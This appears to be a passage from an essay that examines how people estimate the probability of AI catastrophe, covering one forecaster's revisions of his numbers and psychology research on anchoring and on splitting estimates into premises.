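His change to claims 5 and 6 lowered his estimate of the risk. The AI safety community, he wrote, had long feared that AI might go from harmless to unstoppable in one jump, leaving no time to react. He argued that there had instead been several alarming incidents short of catastrophe, and that companies and officials were responding to them. So he raised the chance of stopping a rogue system from 20 to 30 percent. Without this change, his inside view would have been 47 percent instead of 42. He went too far in writing that the past year had "disproven" the fear of a sudden jump, since warnings from today's systems don't rule out a later jump to much stronger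 ones. But the modest increase to 30 percent doesn't depend on that claim.

The same incidents made Robins more worried about the character of AI systems and less worried about people's ability to stop them. These changes nearly cancel out, so reporting only a total would have hidden both.

### The factors applied after the multiplication

Robins reached his 2025 answer by multiplying his inside view by three numbers below one, which he called Bayes factors, to account for considerations outside the eleven claims. He relaxed the factors during the debate with Shapira and changed the approach in 2026.

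| Consideration | June 2025 | End of the debate | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past predictions of doom have failed | × 0.75 | × 0.8 | Dropped |
| Superforecasters think we'll probably be fine | × 0.2 | × 0.4 | 60% weight on their figure |
| AI developers and top officials seem unworried | × 0.6 | × 0.7 | Dropped |
| Combined effect | × 0.09 | × 0.22 | About × 0.41 |
| Total | 2.76%, then 3.38% | 8% | 17.42% |

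Robins multiplied his probability by Bayes factors, which should be applied to the odds instead. A Bayes factor is how likely a piece of evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how likely it is if the claim is false. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Applying the same factors to the odds would have lowered his 37.5 percent to about 5 percent instead of 3.4.

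In the comments on Robins's first post, a reader called Jason pointed out that these factors limited the total to between 0 and 9 percent. Someone who was certain of doom after working through the eleven claims would still have ended at 9 percent. Jason recommended stating both figures at the top of the post, so that readers could see how much of the answer came from the factors rather than the Doom Train.

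Shapira objected that multiplying the factors assumes they are independent. They probably aren't, because superforecasters may be calm partly because the people building AI seem calm. If so, Robins counted some of the same reassurance twice. Shapira also thought the choice of three factors was arbitrary, and suggested adding one for the mass extinctions in Earth's history, which would push the total back up. Robins replied that past extinctions are weak evidence about whether AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years.

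Shapira wanted a single list with no separate corrections. Robins defended the separation by saying that if he had somehow convinced himself that vaccines were dangerous, he should still become much less confident on learning what the experts thought. This is a good reason to adjust for other people's views, though it doesn't settle how large the adjustment should be. Vaccine experts also have far better evidence than anybody has about superintelligence.

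### Did he already have the answer?

Before writing the first post, Robins believed P(doom) was between 1 and 5 percent. His result of 2.76 percent fell near the middle of that range. He told readers to be suspicious of anyone who produces a long argument for something they already believed, but promised that he hadn't set out to confirm his view.

Jason suspected that Robins might have chosen different factors if the eleven claims had led to a different result. Shapira raised a similar point when he asked Robins to forget the calculation and give his intuitive estimate, which was 3 percent. Robins understood why this might look like motivated reasoning, but he thought his intuition came from the factors, because he had already been thinking along those lines.

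Both accounts fit the numbers. With a combined factor of 0.09, any inside view from 11 to 56 percent would have given a total between 1 and 5 percent. Robins could therefore have judged all eleven claims honestly and still been almost sure to confirm what he already thought. The discomfort with the 37.5 percent that he recalled in 2026 probably also contributed to the correction.

However, Robins relaxed the factors in response to new arguments during the debate, which raised his total to 8 percent. This was above his earlier range, though his gut feeling at the end was still about 5 percent. He also said that if people inside the AI companies began to signal that they were worried, he would weaken the factor that relied on their calm.

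### Why he dropped two of the factors

By 2026 Robins considered his correction "completely wrong" because it had cut his estimate by more than a factor of ten.

Robins rejected the argument from failed predictions of doom for two reasons. First, most earlier prophets of doom were cranks or religious zealots, while those warning about AI include Nobel laureates and leading researchers. The only comparable case he could think of was nuclear weapons. Second, nobody could be alive to remember an earlier human extinction, so our survival so far is weak evidence about the danger. Shapira had pressed this second point in 2025, and Robins had conceded that his factor wasn't properly Bayesian but raised it only from 0.75 to 0.8.

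Vasco Grilo had questioned the estimate from the opposite direction in the comments on the first post. He argued that the record of deaths in wars and epidemics makes human extinction orders of magnitude less likely than the loss of a tenth of humanity in one year, and asked why AI should be so different when it would probably kill through war or disease. His argument is harder to dismiss as survivorship bias, because people can observe disasters that kill only some of them. But the record is weak evidence about the case Robins fears most, because a hostile superintelligence, unlike a virus, might look for survivors.

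Commenters had criticized the factor for developers and officials from the start. One who worked in government thought Robins greatly overestimated what top officials know about new risks and advised him to drop the factor. Another quoted Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, as saying that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high". In 2026 Robins called his earlier trust politically naive. Developers may press on because they think the benefits are worth the risk or because they can't stop while their competitors continue. Insiders were also no longer silent, since more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help pace AI development.

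That statement is the kind of signal Robins said in 2025 would change his mind. He attributes most of the rise in his total to flaws in his earlier method and only a modest part to new evidence, but the two causes overlap for this factor, which he dropped partly because of what insiders did in 2026.

Changing only the claims and keeping the old factors would have raised Robins's total from 3.38 to 3.80 percent. Using the new correction with the June 2025 claims would have raised it to 15.5 percent. The new correction therefore accounts for 87 to 97 percent of the rise, depending on which change is made first.

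### What the superforecasters still do to the total

Robins kept one correction. The Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed superforecasters in May and June 2026, and their median probability that AI causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88 percent. He gave this figure 60 percent of the weight and his own inside view 40 percent:

0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

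His inside view corresponds to odds of about 0.73 to 1 and his final figure to about 0.21 to 1, so the correction reduces the odds by a factor of about 3.5. In June 2025, the three factors reduced the odds by a factor of about 16, or 17 after the update.

Robins's method of accounting for the superforecasters has changed less than his language suggests. Multiplying by 0.2 is almost the same as giving an 80 percent weight to a number close to zero, and he describes the 2025 factor as an 80 percent weight. Dropping the other two factors more than doubled his total, and lowering the superforecasters' weight from 80 to 60 percent roughly doubled it again.

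The figure he averages with is so small that its exact size hardly matters. It contributes half a percentage point to the 17.42 percent, and using the superforecasters' 2.4 percent for 2100 instead would have raised the total to 18.3 percent. The weight he gives the figure matters far more. A weight of 80 percent would have lowered the total to 9 percent, and a weight of 40 percent would have raised it to 26 percent.

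Robins trusts superforecasters only partly. They have proved themselves on short-term questions that resolve clearly, but they badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, so he thinks they may be similarly wrong about the danger. *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?* contains a similar argument for deferring less to forecasters on long-run questions while still giving their views some weight. None of this explains why the weight should be 60 percent rather than 50 or 75. Robins calls the figure largely arbitrary, and after discussing the problem with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, he concluded that it was mostly a matter of judgement.

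He also says he could have averaged logarithmically. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, with the same 60 percent weight on the superforecasters, gives about 5 percent, close to his gut feeling of 2025, whereas simple averaging gives 17 percent. The logarithmic result is lower because that method gives a very low estimate much more influence. Simple averaging suits someone who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that his own model is right and a 60 percent chance that the superforecasters are, because the 42 percent then counts in full if his model is right.

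### Which outsiders, and which event

In 2025 Robins took his superforecaster figure of 0.12 percent from the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration. As Jeroen Willems pointed out in the comments, people recruited for their scepticism can't represent superforecasters in general. The survey Robins used in 2026 is a better source because its respondents weren't selected for being sceptical.

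Robins's total still depends on which group's estimate he uses. During the debate, Shapira cited a 32 percent estimate for an AI catastrophe from Samotsvety, the forecasting group whose members are more worried. Giving that figure the same 60 percent weight would put Robins's total at 36 percent. Robins also notes that AI experts and the general public give higher estimates than superforecasters do, but his 2026 calculation doesn't include either group or any prediction market.

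The outside figures also describe a different event from Robins's. Peter Wildeford, who took part in the 2023 study, said in the comments that many of the sceptics took AI very seriously but thought literal extinction unlikely. He put his own p(doom) at 20 to 30 percent and extinction below 5 percent. Willems found that the study had also counted a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but Lukas Finnveden replied that even this leaves out an AI that seizes all power and keeps more than a million people alive. The 2026 question covers disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, which is much broader than extinction, but it also leaves out a tyranny that kills few people. Robins's inside view includes some of those futures through claim 9.

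Readers who disagree with Robins can redo the sum. Someone who gives superforecasters no weight gets 42 percent, and someone who defers to them completely gets less than 1 percent. Hinton's and Carlsmith's estimates are harder to adjust this way, because Hinton explained his move towards other people's estimates in general terms and Carlsmith spread his wider doubts over his premises. Robins also deferred to others before the final sum. In 2025 he thought superalignment research looked like wishful thinking, yet he gave it a 20 percent chance and asked, "who am I to contradict Ilya Sutskever?", the OpenAI co-founder who had led such research there. The 2026 model keeps that 20 percent, so its result may still include a little of Sutskever's optimism even after a reader removes the superforecasters.

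## Experiments on anchoring and on splitting up estimates

No published estimate of AI risk has a control group, so nobody can find out what Carlsmith would have answered if he had never heard of Ord's 10 percent. Psychologists have run controlled experiments on anchoring and on splitting up estimates, but they have mostly studied the two separately and mostly used questions with known answers.

### An arbitrary number and a chain of bets

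Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes a study in which experimenters spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. People first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent in a group that saw 10 and 45 percent in a group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the meaningless number on their estimates.

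People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. The other group saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median estimate of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little for the rest. The same habit should make estimates for a chain of probabilities too high, because each further step makes the product smaller.

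In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel used bets to test how people judge the probability of chains of events. People chose which bag to draw marbles from and put each marble back before drawing again.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw one red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
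| Draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the bet on seven in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to "at least one in seven", choosing the worse bet both times. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring on the chance of success on each draw, which was 90 percent in the seven-in-a-row bet and 10 percent in the at-least-one bet.

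This is evidence for multiplying, because writing down the probability of each step corrects the tendency to overestimate how likely a chain of steps is. When a multiplied estimate is lower than a direct one, it may therefore be the better estimate, contrary to what critics who speak of the multiple-stage fallacy would expect.

But Bar-Hillel told people the chance of success at each step, and the draws were independent, so her experiment can't test the critics' complaint that estimators misjudge the steps. The same person can make both mistakes, with a direct estimate that is too high and a product of step estimates that is too low. The bets' chances of winning also differ by only two percentage points, so people's choices show the direction of the error but little about its size.

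Tversky and Kahneman warned that the mistake about "at least one" events leads people to underestimate the chance that a nuclear reactor will fail, because a failure in any one of many components is enough. Carlsmith's fourth premise is partly an event of this kind, which supports Lifland's worry about readers who picture a single system. If readers underestimate that premise, multiplying the six figures won't correct the mistake.

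### The pull towards even odds

The same article by Tversky and Kahneman also contains evidence for the critics. One group was given 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and named values that the truth had only a 10 percent chance of falling below, or of exceeding. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave the odds for each. If the wording made no difference, the second group should have given odds of 9 to 1. Their median odds were 3 to 1, or 75 percent instead of 90. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the second group had anchored on even odds or on the value in the question.

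A person who puts probabilities on Carlsmith's premises does what the second group did. If her knowledge justifies 90 percent for each of six premises, the product is 53 percent. If her estimates drift to 75 percent each, the product falls to 18 percent. The same drift would raise her estimate for a premise that deserves only 10 percent to 25 percent, multiplying the product by two and a half.

However, the second group's answers were closer to the truth. Events to which the first group had in effect given a 10 percent chance turned out to be true 24 percent of the time, while those to which the second group gave an average of 34 percent turned out to be true 26 percent of the time. The first group was badly overconfident, and the drift towards the middle mostly corrected for that. Moderate probabilities on the premises may therefore accurately express ignorance, even though they multiply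 to a low total.

The middle also depends on how many possibilities the question lists. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, report that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for each listed event. That share is 50 percent for two possibilities and 20 percent for five. This may be one reason AI researchers gave a lower probability to an extremely bad outcome when they had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes. For a premise that is either true or false, the equal share is 50 percent, which is where Soares expected uncertain estimators to end up.

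### Splitting up quantities

The first dedicated test of decomposition used estimates of quantities, not probabilities. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, divided 151 students at the Wharton School into two groups. One group answered questions such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The other answered easier questions about the size of the population, the percentage who smoked and how much each smoker used, and the researchers combined the answers into an estimate.

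They measured error as a ratio, so a student whose answer was twice or half the true figure scored 2. In one set of classes, the median error on the tobacco question was 103 for direct answers and 2.1 for answers in parts. Across all classes, 64 percent of direct answers to this question were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 percent of answers in parts. Splitting up the estimate did worse than answering directly in only one of 13 comparisons. It made almost no difference when students estimated the number of American families, which they already knew roughly.

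Even so, splitting a question didn't always bring people near the truth. The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia students had sent in for a radio contest. Estimates built up from parts were typically off by a factor of about 150 or more, though direct estimates were even worse.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that these early results had been too encouraging. They gave 280 people ten problems, assigned them at random to direct or split versions, and measured error in the same way. The table shows seven of the ten problems.

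| Quantity (United States) | Direct error | Error in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Area in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Number of presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting improved estimates on five of the six problems with answers in the millions or billions, but made them worse on three of the four with small answers. The worst case was immigration from Argentina, where the error grew almost tenfold. People disagreed about each part of that problem as widely as about the whole, so splitting it gave them several hard questions instead of one.

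MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that decomposition is useful when people are very unsure of the answer, the answer is extreme, and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. People are certainly very unsure of the probability of an AI takeover. That probability is extreme if it is Thorstad's one in five million, but not if it is 5 or 20 percent. MacGregor and Armstrong say that extreme could also mean very small, such as an American's chance of about one in 100 million of dying of botulism next year, but they tested only large numbers. An estimator would therefore need to know roughly how big the risk is to know whether this research supports splitting up the estimate.

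The third condition probably holds for some of Carlsmith's premises but not others. People can learn a good deal about the incentives to build AI agents from companies' spending. But judging whether humanity would recover from a trillion-dollar AI disaster may be no easier than judging the whole argument.

MacGregor and Armstrong advise comparing how much people's direct answers vary with how much the recombined answers vary, and using the direct answers if they vary less. Neither Carlsmith's reviewers nor Good Judgment's superforecasters supplied the separate direct estimates that this check needs.

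Splitting a problem into parts also made people slightly less confident. Those who answered directly expected 39 percent of their answers to be within 10 percent of the true value, but only 11 percent were. Those who answered in parts expected 33 percent to be that close, and 9 percent were. A calculation may still make an estimate more convincing to people who only read it.

### Splitting up probabilities

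In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people to estimate several almanac quantities by giving five points on a probability distribution for each, instead of a single guess. The points included extremes that the true value should fall beyond only one time in a hundred. Some people estimated each quantity directly, some estimated parts that the experimenters had chosen, and some chose their own parts.

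Neither kind of decomposition significantly improved accuracy or calibration, which is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. But decomposition did change the direction of the errors. Direct estimates tended to be too low, with the true value often above the top of the range, while estimates made in parts tended to be too high, with the true value often below the bottom. So a disagreement between a direct estimate and a multiplied one is not by itself a reason to prefer either.

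People did equally well whether they split up the estimate themselves or used the experimenters' parts. This matters a little for the AI estimates, because Carlsmith designed his own premises and Robins took his from Shapira.

A more favourable result comes from Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, who had graduate business students answer 32 general knowledge questions in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996). To judge whether a claim A was true, the students considered a related claim B and gave three probabilities, which the researchers combined:

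P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B).

The answers were more accurate than direct ones when scored by squared error. They were also more consistent when students retook the questionnaire. The researchers attribute the gain to the arithmetic, which averages out random errors and makes extreme answers less common.

But the formula takes a weighted average of two probabilities for A, while Carlsmith multiplies a chain of probabilities. Suppose B has a 50 percent chance, and A has a 60 percent chance if B is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false. A's overall probability is then 50 percent. If the student wrongly raises the 60 by a fifth, to 72, the overall probability rises to 56 percent, which is about an eighth higher. In a chain, raising one probability by a fifth raises the product by a fifth. The experiment is better evidence for Carlsmith's other suggestion, to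 name a shared cause, such as the pessimists being right in general, and judge the risk with and without it.

The experiment closest to the step-by-step models of AI takeover risk tested the kind of product that Carlsmith used. Researchers multiplied untrained forecasters' probabilities for single events by their conditional probabilities to get forecasts for several events together. These were no better calibrated than direct forecasts of the same combinations.

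There are few other direct comparisons. A forum post, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research that found only a few studies comparing decomposition with a control group. In one of these, forecasters extended a series of past figures more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random part separately. They had past figures to work from, so the result is little evidence that decomposition helps with premises about unprecedented events.

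### Listing causes

The experiments described so far split an event into conditions that must all be true, or a quantity into factors. Splitting an event into alternative causes, any one of which would be enough, usually has the opposite effect on people's estimates.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. Some people saw a full diagram, and others saw one that left out major branches, such as the ignition system. People with the shorter diagram should have moved all the probability of the missing branches to "all other problems", but they moved only a fraction of it. Even experienced mechanics with the shorter diagram gave that branch about 22 percent, when the answers of mechanics with the full diagram implied 44 percent. They knew that cars have ignition systems, but they gave too little weight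 to the causes the diagram left out.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) built this finding into support theory, which holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to events. A more detailed description brings more supporting evidence to mind and so gets a higher probability. In one of their studies, students estimated that 58 percent of American deaths were due to natural causes. Other students estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 percent.

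Reading a list of ways AI could take over should therefore raise people's estimates of the probability of doom above what they would give when considering the event alone, and reading a list of ways to survive should lower them. This effect may also partly explain why AI researchers gave higher answers when the question named loss of control as the cause.

The fault tree experiment also suggests a weakness in Carlsmith's model. He added only a percentage point or two for catastrophes outside his six premises, although he had allowed that they might make up as much as half of the risk. The mechanics who saw the shorter diagram likewise gave the missing causes about half the weight they should have. Nobody can measure the AI risk that falls outside the premises, but someone who has spent months on those six is badly placed to judge it.

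### When errors in the premises cancel

People often defend decomposition by arguing that mistakes in different steps will cancel out. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988), Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer derived how the random error in a decomposed estimate depends on its components.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln P = ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ.

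The error in ln P is therefore the sum of the errors in the separate terms. Suppose each of *n* premises has a typical error (a standard deviation) of *s* in log terms, and any two errors have a correlation of *r*. The typical error of the sum is then

*s* × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)).

If *r* is 0, the errors are unrelated and the total error grows with the square root of the number of premises. If *r* is 1, a person who overestimates one premise overestimates all of them equally, and the total error is *n* times *s*.

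An error of 0.2 in the natural log of a probability multiplies or divides that probability by about 1.22, so a premise that should be given 50 percent might be given 61 or 41 percent. The results for six premises are as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Typical error in the product | Range if the correct figure is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Factor of 1.6 | 3.1% to 8.2% |
| 0.2 | Factor of 2.0 | 2.5% to 10% |
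| 0.5 | Factor of 2.5 | 2% to 12.5% |
| 1 | Factor of 3.3 | 1.5% to 16.6% |

Even when the errors are uncorrelated, they never cancel completely, and the product is less accurate in relative terms than any single premise. Decomposition helps only if the error in the product is smaller than the error the person would have made by estimating directly. If a direct estimate would typically be wrong by a factor of two, six premises of this quality give a better answer only when the correlation is below 0.2.

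Adding more premises helps only if the smaller questions are easier. Suppose an estimator splits each of the six premises in two but is still off by 0.2 on each. The typical error in the product rises from a factor of 1.6 to 2.0 if the errors are unrelated, and from 3.3 to 11 if they are fully shared. MacGregor and Armstrong similarly note that if two components are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high.

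Anchoring that affects all the premises in the same direction produces shared errors. Someone who overestimates the probability of each of six premises by 10 percent will get a product 77 percent too high. Repeating the exercise and averaging the results won't remove this error, because the same bias will affect every attempt. The calculation by Ravinder and colleagues covers only random error, so it doesn't apply to this bias.

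The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers give a rough idea of how strongly people's estimates for different premises are correlated. This calculation uses the ten of the twelve reviewers whose figures were not close to zero, and it treats the last premise as certain for David Wallace, who gave no figure for it. The products of the reviewers' estimates typically differed from the group's geometric average by a factor of about 6. The factor would have been about 3.6 if their differences on one premise had been unrelated to their differences on the others, and about 19 if those differences had been perfectly correlated. The actual factor corresponds to an average correlation of a little over 0.2.

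Ten people are far too few to estimate that number precisely, and disagreement is not the same as error. The calculation also misses any bias that all ten shared. For example, if everyone who read the draft had moved towards Carlsmith's figures, they would have agreed more with one another.

### Five percent or one in 15 million

The largest effect in this field comes from a survey about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the probability that humanity will go extinct by 2100 from any cause. Their median answer was 5 percent, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2 percent.

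In a follow-up survey, the institute first gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction by 2100 fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000.

The institute changed two things at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The lightning example may have been an anchor, because a person who feels that human extinction is much less likely than a death by lightning will choose an X well above 300,000. The new format may also have let people give an answer they wouldn't have thought of as a percentage. One in 15 million is about 0.000007 percent, and few people would write that down when 1 percent already sounds small.

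The lower figure isn't necessarily closer to what people believe. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for risks below 1 percent, such as the number of people per 100,000, but advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. Readers may take the bigger number for the bigger risk and think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. Some respondents may have made the same mistake and written a large X because they were worried.

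Either way, 5 percent and 1 in 15 million can't both be stable opinions that these people held before the survey. A headline based on a public poll could have used either figure.

The tournament's experts and superforecasters had also answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it probably mattered less for the tournament's participants, because most experts already had well-thought-out views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but it is an opinion rather than a research result. Tversky and Kahneman found that people with statistical training avoid the simplest errors but make similar ones on harder problems when they rely on intuition.

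Decomposition helps here because it keeps people away from tiny probabilities, which they express very inconsistently. All of Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities lie between 40 and 95 percent, and a person who means 40 percent will probably give much the same answer when asked for odds. The advantage disappears if one of the premises itself seems very unlikely. Several superforecasters gave the later premises figures of a few percent or less, and they might have given very different figures if asked to answer in the form "1 in X".

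### From almanac questions to AI

The gains in accuracy are the hardest results to apply to AI. Splitting the question let students who didn't know how much tobacco America produced use their rough knowledge of how many Americans there were and how much their friends smoked. Estimators have some knowledge of this kind about AI, such as what companies are building, but none about how often civilisations recover when machines start to take power from them.

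Part of the benefit of splitting up an estimate may also come from extra thought, since people who answer six questions usually spend longer on the subject than people who answer one. Carlsmith and Robins had both already thought about AI risk for a long time, so they had less to gain from this.

Anchoring probably carries over better, because it doesn't require a known answer. People moved towards the number on the wheel because they were unsure, and they are at least as unsure about AI. But the size of the effect may be quite different, since a headline figure, unlike the number on the wheel, may contain information.

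Research on how people reconcile two conflicting estimates is closer to the problem of back-fitting. MacGregor and Armstrong describe a 1991 experiment by MacGregor and Lichtenstein in which people estimated the same quantity by two methods and then revised their answer. The revised figures generally fell between the two, as if people had averaged them. Someone who has believed for years that the risk is 20 percent, but whose premises multiply to 2 percent, might likewise settle on a figure in between. If they then publish only premises that fit the new total, readers won't know that they started from 20 percent.

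None of these experiments gave people a headline figure and then compared those who estimated in parts with those who estimated directly. Such an experiment would show whether decomposition protects people from anchoring, and it wouldn't require knowing the true risk of an AI takeover. Researchers could show half of a group a news report with a 1 percent estimate and the other half a report with a 20 percent estimate. Within each half, they would randomly assign people either to estimate the risk directly or to work through the premises without seeing the running product. If decomposition protects people, the gap between the two halves' estimates should be smaller among those who worked through the premises.

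The researchers would have to compare the products as well as the separate answers, because the shift on any single premise could be too small to notice.
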